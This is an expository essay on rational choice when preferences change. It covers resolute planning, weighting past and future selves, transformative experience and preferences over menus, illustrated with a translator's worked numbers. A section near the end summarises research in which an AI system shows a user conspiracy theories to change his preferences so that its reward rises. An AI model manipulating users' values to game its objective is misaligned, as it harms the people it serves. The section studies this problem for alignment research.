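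Resolute planning differs from possibilism. Possibilists think the translator should accept the novel even though she would rush it. A resolute planner accepts it because she won't rush it, and if she really is resolute, actualists will also tell her to accept. McClennen's controversial claim is that, at the second choice node, it can be rational to take Careful while preferring Shortcut.

This claim is most attractive when both selves would benefit. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an example. At the start of a coffee break, someone would rather watch one episode of a television series than none, and would rather watch none than two. After one episode, they will want a second, and after the second they will wish they had stopped at one. A sophisticated planner watches nothing, even though at every point they would rather watch one episode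 than none.

The translator is in a similar position if her later self values the routine job at 1, Careful at 3 and Shortcut at 7. Both selves then prefer translating the novel carefully to taking the routine job. For such cases, David Gauthier proposed that when the time comes to carry out a resolution, the agent should ask whether doing so will leave them better off than if they had never made it. Without the resolution, the translator would have taken the routine job, and since 3 is more than 1, she should translate the novel carefully. If her later self valued the routine job at 5, she would not have to keep the resolution under this rule.

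Gauthier first developed this argument for dealings between two people, using an example from David Hume. Two farmers would both benefit from helping each other harvest, but one farmer's field ripens first. Once his neighbour has helped him, that farmer has nothing to gain by helping in return. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone. If the first farmer were the sort of person who keeps agreements to return help, and the neighbour knew it, both would do better.

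The standard objection to resolute planning appeals to separability, the principle that a choice at a later node should be the same as it would be if the tree began there. If another translator took over the half-finished novel, with the same options and preferences as the original translator's later self, nobody would expect her to take Careful because of someone else's plan. The original translator can't get the routine job back either, so the comparison between 10 and 6 no longer bears on her choice. If she took Careful for the sake of the plan, she would be moved, in a phrase Thoma uses, by the "dead hand of the past".

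Separability allows the past to matter when it affects the outcomes still available. The translator may expect to trust herself less after breaking a resolution, or she may dislike breaking one. These considerations belong in the utilities of the outcomes. If they make Careful the better option at the second node, she can choose it without going against her preferences.

Defenders of resolution respond that it is better to judge an agent's whole way of making decisions than to judge each act by itself, as separability requires. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, illustrates the disagreement. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The money will arrive in the morning, and they can keep it whether or not they drink. Someone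 who considers only future consequences will see no reason to drink in the afternoon. Knowing this at midnight, they probably can't form the intention, so they don't get the money. A resolute person can form the intention and get the money, but then they have to drink the toxin when doing so no longer benefits them.

The puzzle also matters for securitism and for Hedden's view. The translator can secure a careful translation by deciding on it only if she can make that decision sincerely, and she may be unable to do so if she is certain that she will go back on it.

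### Intentions as constraints

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that plans are useful even without artificial rewards for having intentions. People have limited time and information, and they make mistakes in reasoning, so it helps to settle some questions in advance. Someone who plans to attend a conference can choose sessions later, but the plan rules out attending a faculty meeting held at the same time. They normally reconsider the plan only if they learn something new.

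In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) uses Bratman's theory to explain how a decision can make a later act rational. In his version of the Ulysses story, Ulysses is walking home to dinner and will pass a bar where his friends are drinking. He wants to go home, but he knows he will prefer the bar when they call to him. Jon Elster's solution is for him to take another route. Scott Shapiro suggested that a genuine decision to go home makes entering the bar impossible. Verbeek replies that this would be a perfect cure for weakness of will, because no one who had genuinely decided to do something could fail to do it. On Verbeek's account, Ulysses can still enter the bar, but his plan gives him a reason not to consider it.

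Ulysses has this reason because he suspects that, outside the bar, his preferences will reflect the merits of the two options less accurately than they do now. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but expects to seek their company in a few years. Mark has no reason to resolve to avoid them for life, because what is good for him will have changed. On this account, the earlier plan has authority because the agent made it under better conditions, not because it came first. The translator would therefore have to ask whether her later wish for free evenings will be a misjudgment or a reasonable change in what she values.

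Richard Holton gives intentions a similar role in his account of willpower. He describes resolutions as plans people make to overcome temptation, and willpower as the ability not to revise them. Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, points out that the usual economic model cannot accommodate willpower of this kind, because it treats a person as a series of separate agents, each choosing at one time. An earlier agent can change a later one's options or incentives, but its plan is only a prediction of what the later agents will do.

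Gold proposes adding the person over time as another agent. The self at each moment can then ask "What should we do?" and do its part. In the earlier example of the report and the four films, every self except the first most wants the report written on the first Saturday, while the first self prefers the second Saturday because of its present bias. If the first self thought of itself as part of the whole person, it could write the report without outside pressure.

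### The standard for judging a resolution

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* challenges both Gauthier's argument and the idea of cooperation between selves. Both are meant to show that resisting temptation serves the agent's own ends, which decision theorists usually define by the agent's preferences among outcomes. Those preferences stay the same in the farmers' case, so they provide a fixed standard for comparing ways of deciding, but in a case of temptation they change, and the standard changes with them.

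The translator's best strategy by her first utility function is to accept the novel and take Careful, which has a utility of 10. Her best strategy by her later utility function is to accept and take Shortcut, which has a utility of 7. Gauthier's rule compares Careful only with the routine job, which both selves like less. But the later self can also take Shortcut, and a way of deciding that led to it would be better still by her utility function. The claim that resolution leaves the translator better off "by her own lights" is therefore true at the first node but false at the second.

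One response is to judge choices by something deeper than preferences, such as the agent's more basic desires, which a tempted person's preferences may misrepresent. If the translator's basic desires stay the same and favour a good book over free evenings, taking Careful is rational simply because it is the best option, and no special theory of resolution is needed. But if her basic desires also change, the original problem remains.

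Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, defends the standard based on desires. She argues that under this standard, the central requirements of decision theory, including the requirement to choose what one prefers, apply only to agents who want stable dispositions to choose. Other agents are freer to act against a passing preference.

### Resolution when the later self changes

Resolute planning works best against a brief temptation. The television viewer wants to stop after one episode both before and after the break, and only the self during the break disagrees. The case for resolute planning is much weaker when preferences change permanently. Mark will not return to his childhood view of girls, so no later self will be glad that he kept to it.

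A plan should include exceptions for new information. In the earlier example, the translator should resolve to be careful unless the publisher goes bankrupt. If she resolved to be careful whatever happened, she would lose the extra 0.4 she could gain by acting on the news. To benefit from the exception, she must be able to tell real news from a convenient excuse.

If the translator's competence will improve, keeping to a plan may lead to a worse result. Suppose that halfway through the novel she will be skilled enough to find a way of finishing it worth 12, which she can't identify now. Sticking strictly to Careful would then leave her 2 worse off. She could resolve to be careful unless she finds something better, but this leaves the decision to her later judgment, which is what Ulysses wanted to avoid.

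If she forgets that good reviews would lead to a second edition, she can still follow her plan to be careful, because the plan preserves her conclusion after she has lost the reasons for it. Forgetting is a problem only if she forgets the plan itself, since it then can't guide her.

A tired translator may be unable to work out whether care is worth the effort but still able to follow a decision she made when rested. Resolution then protects her from her own poor reasoning. But tiredness may also weaken her ability to stick to a decision, in which case resolution may not help. Verbeek similarly sets aside the case in which Ulysses is simply weak-willed, because it is hard to see how a mere decision could counteract the loss of the powers he needs to carry it out.

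The value of a resolution therefore depends on p, the probability that the later self will remember it and carry it out. If the translator expects to be rested and p is 0.9, accepting the novel is worth 9.2. If she expects to be exhausted and p is 0.4, it is worth 5.2, and she should take the routine job. If she counts on the full 10 because she feels determined today, she is making the naive planner's mistake about her own willpower.

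## Which preferences should count when preferences will change

The sophisticated translator predicts her later choice but values the result by her present preferences, although her later self will have to live with it. Knowing what she will want doesn't settle how much weight those later preferences should have now. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that people side with the earlier self less readily when the change is lasting, as it can be when someone becomes a parent, than when it is a brief temptation.

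### Counting only present preferences

The simplest answer is that only present preferences count. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a view of this kind, the present-aim theory, which holds that people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve their present aims.

A story in the same book shows the appeal of this view. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years and, because of his socialist ideals, intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to who he is, so the wishes of a middle-aged man without them give him no reason not to sign.

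The present-aim theory supports the young man in binding his later self. But it equally supports the older man in trying to get free, because by then his present aims will be those of a landowner. If he acts on his present aims at both times, he may pay one lawyer to draw up the document and later pay another to overturn it.

Present tastes can also be a poor guide to later enjoyment. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension and receive a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety. If he went by his present taste for rollercoasters, he would pay, even though he probably won't love the trip at ninety.

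A defender of the theory can say that Erik already wants to enjoy himself in old age. More generally, people's present preferences may already include as much concern for their later preferences as they want to have. Pettigrew answers by separating what a person values at a given time from the utilities they should use to decide at that time. Even if Erik cares about what he will want at ninety, he can still ask how much he ought to care.

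### Explaining the change away

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's tastes often stay the same when they appear to change. On their account, someone who listens to more and more music has become better at getting enjoyment from it, but doesn't care more about enjoying it than before. They explained addiction and the effects of advertising in a similar way, without any change in tastes.

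This works well for Erik, who wants physical pleasure at every age but will get it from different things. It also explains what is wrong with an argument that Pettigrew's brother made about broccoli. He hated broccoli, and he didn't want to learn to like it because he would then eat it.

Pettigrew's main example is a harder case. Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, so the conservation job would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Erik wants pleasure all along, but it is hard to name one thing that Aneri always wants. The most natural candidate is getting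 whatever she endorses at the time. The value of a career would then be the sum of how well each moment of it satisfies the preferences she has at that moment.

Pettigrew has two objections to this. One concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she will badly want to have finished it, though she won't much care for the writing itself. Once she has finished, she will no longer care about having finished. She will never have what she wants while she wants it, so the total gives her no reason to write. But it would hardly be irrational for her to work towards something she values.

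The other objection is that using the total makes it too easy to justify a change of values. Aneri would have to join the police because she would get more of what she would then want. The same reasoning would favour any change of values, however drastic, that left her better satisfied. An agent that could rewrite its own utility function might give itself preferences that are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew doubts that someone who would accept every such change really values anything.

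Another proposal, close to one by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, is to consult the agent's preferences about their own preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend whose attitude he may pick up. The proposal settles his case only because his wish is stable. Someone who becomes a parent may come to love family life and also to be glad that they love it, in which case both kinds of preference change together. It is also unclear why preferences about preferences should take priority. A person who dislikes their own tastes could resolve the conflict by changing either the tastes or the dislike.

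### How a life seems to the person leading it

In some cases, whatever a person chooses, they will wish they had chosen the other option. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who knows they will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. If this person tries to follow the preferences they will have after the choice, they will keep changing their mind, because planning to marry gives them a reason to stay unmarried, and planning to stay unmarried gives them a reason to marry.

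Bykvist avoids this circle by leaving out some of these preferences. He argues that prudence depends only on how a person feels about a life while they are leading it. Suppose this person would value marriage at 6 and single life at 8 if they married, but marriage at 5 and single life at 3 if they stayed single. The 8 and the 5 don't count, because they are opinions about a life the person is not leading. That leaves 6 for marriage and 3 for single life, so the person should marry, even though they will then wish they hadn't.

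Rankings alone cannot settle the choice, because each possible self ranks the other life higher. The two options differ only in how strongly each self prefers the other life, which has to be measured on a common scale.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that two claims many people would accept can contradict each other when a person's preferences depend on the life they choose. The first is that a person's preferences determine what is better for them, and the second is that their desires determine what is good for them. Suppose that if someone married, they would like being married but would like being single even more, and that if they stayed single, they would dislike it. By the desires they would have in each life, marriage is good for them and single life is bad. But by the preference they would have once married, single life is better, so something bad for them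 would be better for them than something good.

### Averaging across selves

If only the self leading a life has a say about it, someone who dreads a future life gets no say before it begins. If only present preferences count, the later self gets none. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent person as one who always acts so as to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires. Pettigrew makes this idea precise by treating a person's successive selves as a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities:

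U(a, s) = w₁ · u₁(a, s) + w₂ · u₂(a, s) + … + wₙ · uₙ(a, s)

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Here a is an option, and s is a possible course of events, described in enough detail to include the agent's preferences at each time. In s, the self at time i has utility function uᵢ, which has weight wᵢ. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. P(s | a) is the agent's present degree of belief that s will happen if it takes a. The agent should choose the option with the highest EU.

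The rule averages the selves' utilities but not their beliefs. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self uses its own best estimate, taking into account whatever it knows about the others' beliefs. They could complain if it used only its own utilities, because they don't all want the same things.

Suppose the translator could move abroad. Staying would leave her preferences as they are and is worth 6 to her present and later selves alike. Moving is worth 3 to her present self, who would miss her friends, but 10 to the self it would create. If the later self has weight w and the present self has the rest, staying is worth 6 and moving is worth

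3(1 − w) + 10w = 3 + 7w.

She should move if w is more than 3/7, or about 0.43. Moving is worth 5.1 if w is 0.3, so she should stay, and 6.5 if she weights her present and later selves equally, so she should move. w would be 0 if she counted only her present preferences, and 1 if she counted only how she would feel about each life once she was leading it.

The self who had moved might think little of the life she left behind, but this doesn't enter the calculation, because only selves who exist in a course of events help determine its value. Pettigrew's rule matches Bykvist's view on this point.

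Pettigrew also argues that the compromise must be a weighted average. Suppose three friends value the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and darts at 6, 9 and 3. Someone proposes 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts as the group's values. Changing the 1 to a 4 would bring the proposal closer to all three friends' views. If distance is measured as in ordinary geometry, every compromise except a weighted average can be moved closer to everyone's views at once. This supports averaging if a compromise ought to stay as close as possible to the views it combines. But it gives no reason to choose any particular weights, and in the translator's case the weights determine the answer.

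### Choosing the weights

Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on the weights, though some are more reasonable than others. Drawing on Parfit's work on personal identity, he suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example those who share more of its memories and values. This keeps people from abandoning what they care about whenever another set of values would be easier to satisfy. He would also give some weight to past selves when the present self benefits from sacrifices they made.

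Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that this offers much guidance. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He would like to do so, but knows he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando can reasonably commit himself, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired self.

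Burri then reverses the case. Fernanda would like the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should make sure the money goes on portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and so deserve more weight. Someone who averages can accept this by letting moral quality affect the weights too. But they can accept nearly any other verdict in the same way, so the answer depends mostly on how they choose the weights. Burri adds that she doesn't think decision theory can do much better.

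### When the weights move with the self

The weights cause another problem when the agent makes more than one choice. Suppose the translator has accepted the novel and can later finish it or quit. At first she gives her earlier and later selves equal weight. When she comes to choose between finishing and quitting, she gives her later self a weight of 0.8, because she feels closer to her current outlook than to the one she has lost.

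| | Utility to earlier self | Utility to later self | Average with equal weights | Average with 0.8 on later self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Quit | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |

At the start, the translator scores finishing at 6 and quitting at 5, but later she scores finishing at 3.6 and quitting at 6.8. She hasn't learned anything new, and her later preferences are exactly the ones she predicted. Each self takes the other's preferences into account, but the two are dynamically inconsistent because they give different weights to the earlier and later preferences. The later self would quit if she gave her own preferences any weight above 4/7.

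Averaging therefore doesn't remove the need for sophisticated planning. If the routine job is worth 5.5 to both selves, a naive translator accepts the novel because she expects an average of 6, then quits and ends up with an outcome she originally valued at 5. A sophisticated translator predicts this and takes the routine job.

A naive translator can even leave both of her selves worse off than if she had never changed her contract. Suppose the contract covers only half the novel, which amounts to quitting. At the start, she gives up something worth 0.1 to each self to extend the contract to the whole book. Later, she gives up another 0.1 to get out of the extension. She then has the original contract again, but each self is 0.2 worse off. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes a person irrational, but it gives the translator a reason to look for weights that don't change.

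If both selves used the equal weights, the later one would finish the novel. More generally, if the weights for each course of events stay fixed and the agent updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, every self maximises the same average, and plans stay consistent. This has several costs:

- No self could give extra weight to those closest to it, because who is closest changes over time. Pettigrew's suggestion about psychological closeness would have to go.
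- People could never put an abandoned ambition behind them. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. With fixed weights, the musician she used to be would count for as much when she chose a career as she had when she still wanted to play.
- Somebody has to fix the weights. If the earliest self does it, she can give herself nearly all the weight and bind every later self to her wishes, as the young nobleman tried to do.

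Giving every year of life the same weight would avoid this favouritism. But a thirty-year-old who expected to live to eighty would then give this year's preferences a weight of only 1/80, and the 49 years still to come a combined weight of about 0.61. If the translator's past selves would have valued the two options as she does now, that is well over the 3/7 needed to favour moving abroad. Almost any lasting conversion that pleased the convert would be worth undergoing, which was also the objection to adding up satisfaction moment by moment.

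### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

All these calculations depend on a 10 for the later self counting as more than a 6 for the present one. But the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If the translator halved all the utilities of the self who had moved, the new numbers would represent that self's preferences just as well. Moving would then be worth at most 5, and she should stay whatever the weights. R. A. Briggs raised this problem for a person's different selves in 2015, and economists had long known of the same problem in comparing different people's utilities.

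Pettigrew considers several ways to put the preferences of two selves on a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy to judge whether it would be better to be one person in one situation or another person in another. To apply this to selves, someone without children would have to judge whether losing their job now would be worse than being a parent whose child had lost a job. Pettigrew thinks people may be unable to make such comparisons in exactly the cases where they most need to.

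A mechanical alternative is to assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. But then a person could make a lemon ice cream more valuable just by thinking of a worse form of torture. The torture would become the new 0, and the value of every other outcome except the best would rise.

If Aneri joins the police, she will come to value being a police officer more. Eating chocolate ice cream will then mean eating it as a police officer, so she can't truthfully say that its value is the same as before, even if she likes the flavour exactly as much. The same is true of vanilla. But she can truthfully say that the difference in value between the two flavours hasn't changed, which fixes the unit of her new scale but not its zero.

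The choice of zero matters here because the translator's decision determines which later self will exist. If she adds 3 to all the utilities of the self who moves, moving gains 3w and staying gains nothing. If the same selves existed whatever she chose, adding 3 to all of one self's utilities would raise the value of every option equally, so the zero wouldn't matter.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in value over time with a difference in value at one time. Aneri might judge that the value she places on being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen by as much as she used to value that outcome above being one who eats vanilla. If she used to give the chocolate outcome 3 and the vanilla outcome 2.5, the chocolate outcome is now worth 3.5 on her old scale. Together with a second judgement of this kind about another outcome, this fixes the zero and the unit of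 her new scale relative to the old one.

This requires Aneri only to compare differences, not to measure how strongly she feels. But the police officer she would become is best placed to make the comparison, because she can remember what she used to value. Aneri has to decide before then, so she must guess what the officer would say.

### Experiences that one has to have to understand

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make this guess in some important decisions. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned otherwise. Frank Jackson's example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's values. For some people, becoming a parent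 is transformative in both ways.

Paul argues that someone deciding whether to adopt a child, for example, can't choose rationally by working out expected utilities. To do the calculation, they need to know how much they value being a parent. This depends partly on what being a parent is like, which they can't know until they are one.

The argument has less force against those who think a rational choice is one that maximises expected utility, however the person arrived at it. On their view, the utility must exist, but the person doesn't have to know it. Paul sometimes hints that the utility may not exist before the experience. Pettigrew points out that this suggestion needs further argument, because on some views of utility, such as the view that it measures pleasure, the utility can be settled in advance and still be unknown.

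Paul's own solution is to choose by the value of discovery, or revelatory value. A person who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate, should ask whether they want to find out what it is like instead of trying to estimate how much they would enjoy it. A prospective parent could likewise ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become.

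Pettigrew objects that the outcomes are still the same, since nobody can discover the taste of durian without eating it. If the enjoyment mattered before, it still matters, but the proposal leaves it out. The proposal also leaves out everything else the person cares about, including moral and aesthetic considerations that they know well. Being unable to know one component of the value doesn't seem to be a reason to ignore all the others.

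Pettigrew and several other philosophers prefer to treat an unknown utility like any other unknown fact. Suppose a man is sure that his application to adopt would succeed. From talking to parents, he concludes there is a 10% chance that he would value being a parent at 10, a 60% chance at 3 and a 30% chance at −12. The expected utility of applying is then 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0 to him, he should not apply.

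The same method works when someone is unsure how their values will change. If the translator thinks she is equally likely to value life abroad at 10 or at 2 once she has moved, then with equal weights moving is worth 4.5 instead of 6.5, so she should stay. She might do better with a trial year abroad, which would keep her options open.

Paul accepts that people can form such probabilities but thinks that choosing based on them is inauthentic. When people choose between familiar flavours of ice cream, they can imagine eating each one. The prospective father has only statistics about other parents. Paul thinks that if the father relies on them, he gives up making the decision for himself and faces "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

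This may not make the choice irrational. A patient who has never had an operation may ask former patients how they feel about it, and few people would say that the patient has let them make the decision. The prospective father also uses his own judgment, since he decides which parents resemble him and how much weight to give his present attachments against those of the father he might become. Paul's point is stronger if the father has only the statistics, because an average over strangers may be a poor guide to his own case.

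### Changing reward functions

Someone who makes decisions on another person's behalf also needs to know which of that person's preferences count, particularly if the decisions can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that serve a user. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an action in one state of the world leads to another state with some probability and a single reward function scores each step. The extended model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the user's cognitive state θ, which the system's actions can change. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can receive different scores depending on which reward function is used.

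In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores seeing them at −100. Once the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores seeing more at 100. No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

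| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as they are at each step | Can favour changing the user |
| Final reward | The user as they are at the end | Gives even more scope for changing the user |
| Initial reward | The user as they were at the start | Can lock in the user's first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Rules out helping the user improve on this, and can still favour influence |
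| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user at the current step only | Limits what the system can do, and can still favour influence |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide which is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the user could reach | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

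Several of these correspond to answers that philosophers have given for a single person. Real-time reward is close to adding up satisfaction moment by moment, and over three steps it favours converting Bob, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Initial reward counts only the preferences the user starts with, as the young nobleman did. This can harm the user. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

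ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It permits only policies that every reachable version of the user considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. From these, it selects a policy such that no other permitted policy is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this much caution or make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

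This framework allows any rule that scores a whole course of events, so Pettigrew's weighted average would also fit. If doing nothing is worth 0, giving the conspiracy theorist's scores a fixed weight of more than 1/2 would make converting Bob come out better than doing nothing.

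## Choosing which options to leave to a later self

When the translator chooses between Safe and Ambitious, she also decides which options her later self will have. If she takes the novel, her later self will choose between Careful and Shortcut, but if she takes the routine job, there will be nothing left to decide. Economists call the set of options left to a later self a menu. An agent's choices among menus show what it expects of its later self. An agent that would pay to add an option expects its later self to use it well, and an agent that would pay to remove one expects the option to cause trouble.

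### Keeping options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who like every menu at least as much as any smaller menu contained in it. He showed that, under weak conditions, such an agent ranks menus as if it were unsure what its later tastes would be and expected to pick the best item by whichever taste it turned out to have:

V(M) = Σ p(s) · max over b in M of U(b, s)

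Here M is the menu, p(s) is the probability of having taste s later, and U(b, s) is the utility of item b under that taste. Adding an item can raise the highest utility available under a taste but can't lower it, so a larger menu is never worse.

Suppose the translator can choose now what kind of book she will translate next year, or decide later. She thinks she is equally likely to have either of two tastes by then.

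| Book | Utility under taste 1 | Utility under taste 2 | Value if she commits to it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| History | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Poetry | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If she has to commit now, she should choose poetry. But a menu with the novel and the history is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 8 = 9, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2 in value to keep those two options open. Adding poetry to that menu gains her nothing, because poetry isn't her favourite under either taste. If she knew her later taste, no menu would be worth more than its best item, so she would have no reason to give up anything for flexibility.

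Kreps's result doesn't determine which later tastes the agent has in mind. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of someone who prefers whichever menu has more items. With three items, two different lists of equally likely tastes fit this person's choices.

| Item | List 1, taste 1 | List 1, taste 2 | List 1, taste 3 | List 2, taste 1 | List 2, taste 2 | List 2, taste 3 |
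|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A menu's score is the sum of the best utility it offers under each taste. On both lists, all three items together score 6, any pair scores 5 and any single item scores less than a pair. Dekel and colleagues tell the lists apart by putting lotteries on the menus. On List 1, a menu that offers A or a coin toss between B and C scores 5, and adding a coin toss between A and B makes no difference. On List 2, the same menu scores 4.5, and the extra coin toss raises the score to 5. Of the two, only someone with the tastes on List 2 would therefore pay for the extra lottery.

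If every possible later taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, an agent's choices among menus of lotteries determine an essentially unique set of tastes. They don't determine how probable each taste is, because halving a taste's probability and doubling its utilities leaves the value of every menu unchanged.

The same work also dropped Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse. An agent may want fewer options for strategic reasons, or because it fears temptation or finds long menus hard to think through. The agent also doesn't need to list everything that might happen, because the formula uses only how much the agent might come to value each option. The translator, for example, can't yet describe the improvements she might find halfway through the novel, but she can guess how much one would be worth.

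### Temptation and the cost of self-control

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. This person may choose a vegetarian restaurant over one that serves both dishes, even if they would order the vegetarian dish at either. Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu as follows:

U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

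The commitment utility u gives the value of an item when nothing else is on the menu. The temptation utility v measures how tempting the item is at the time of choice. The later self picks the item with the highest u + v. The menu's value is the u of that item minus the disutility of self-control, which is the v of the most tempting item minus the v of the item picked.

For the translator, u is 10 for Careful and 2 for Shortcut. Suppose v is 0 for Careful and 5 for Shortcut. Then u + v is 10 for Careful and 7 for Shortcut, so she takes Careful, at a self-control cost of 5. The menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 from the routine job. She should turn the novel down even though she would translate it carefully, because resisting Shortcut would be too unpleasant. If she could remove Shortcut without any sacrifice, the novel would be worth 10.

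If v for Shortcut is 9 instead, its u + v is 11 and she chooses Shortcut. She has no self-control cost, but the menu is worth only 2, the same value a sophisticated planner who predicted this choice would give it. As v grows relative to u, the self-control cost becomes so large that the later self always follows v, as in Strotz's model.

The formula depends on an assumption that Gul and Pesendorfer call Set Betweenness. If someone likes one menu at least as much as another, the menu that combines them must be no better than the first and no worse than the second. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that this rules out some ordinary kinds of temptation. A dieter who wants to eat broccoli may dislike having either cake or crisps on the menu, and dislike having both even more. The menu with all three foods is then worse than both of the menus it combines,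 broccoli with cake and broccoli with crisps. This preference is reasonable if she doesn't know which snack will tempt her, since each one adds to the chance that she will give in.

### What separates the two models

Kreps assumes that the present self accepts the later self's tastes as a measure of value. If the translator comes to prefer history, the history becomes the better book for her. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, u alone determines which item is best, and a later craving for one item makes the others harder to choose without making that item more valuable. A later wish for free evenings may therefore be a reason to keep Shortcut on the menu in Kreps's model and a reason to remove it in Gul and Pesendorfer's, even if the later self would take Shortcut in both cases.

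An agent can treat the utility lost to self-control as a chance that her later self will choose the worse option. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) considers a later self who has no self-control and whose temptation varies in strength. This later self maximises v + A·u, where A is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In the example where v is 5 for Shortcut, she takes Careful if 10A is more than 5 + 2A, which requires A to be above 5/8. She therefore takes Shortcut with probability 5/8, and the menu is worth 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5, the same as before.

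Dekel and Lipman prove that every ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a model of this kind. An earlier self has the same reason to restrict a later self who is always careful, at a cost, as one who is careful three times in eight. *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation* (Chatterjee and Krishna, 2009) also uses chance, with an "alter ego" who appears at random and makes the later choice.

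### When binding is worth its cost

The translator's later self may find a better way to finish the novel, but she may also rush it. Suppose that after Ambitious she finds and takes an improved option worth 14 with probability g, takes Shortcut with probability e, and otherwise takes Careful. All the values come from the translator's present utility function. Leaving the later self free is then worth

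14g + 2e + 10(1 − g − e) = 10 + 4g − 8e.

The translator could instead bind her later self to Careful, for example with a contract that fixes how she must work. If this costs c, the novel is worth 10 − c. Binding is better than leaving her free when

c < 8e − 4g.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from leaving the later self free. Shortcut loses 8 compared with Careful, an improvement gains 4, and binding prevents both. If an improvement is more than twice as likely as Shortcut, the right-hand side is negative, and she shouldn't bind her later self even if binding itself loses her nothing.

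The table compares the options when binding costs 1. The routine job is worth 6 throughout.

| Expected change | g | e | Leave free | Bind | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly growth | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 9 | Novel, free |
| Mostly decline | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 9 | Novel, bound |
| Severe decline | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 9 | Novel, bound |
| Much of both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9 | Novel, free |

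In the last case, the translator should still leave her later self free, even though that self rushes the novel almost a third of the time. If the translator ignored the possibility of growth, she would value freedom at 7.6 and pay to bind a later self who would have done slightly better if left free.

The novel is better than the routine job if either c or 8e − 4g is below 4. If c is 5, the translator facing severe decline should take the routine job, because the novel would be worth only 5 with binding and 4.8 without it. With a milder decline, the novel is worth 7.2 without binding, so she should accept it despite the risk of Shortcut.

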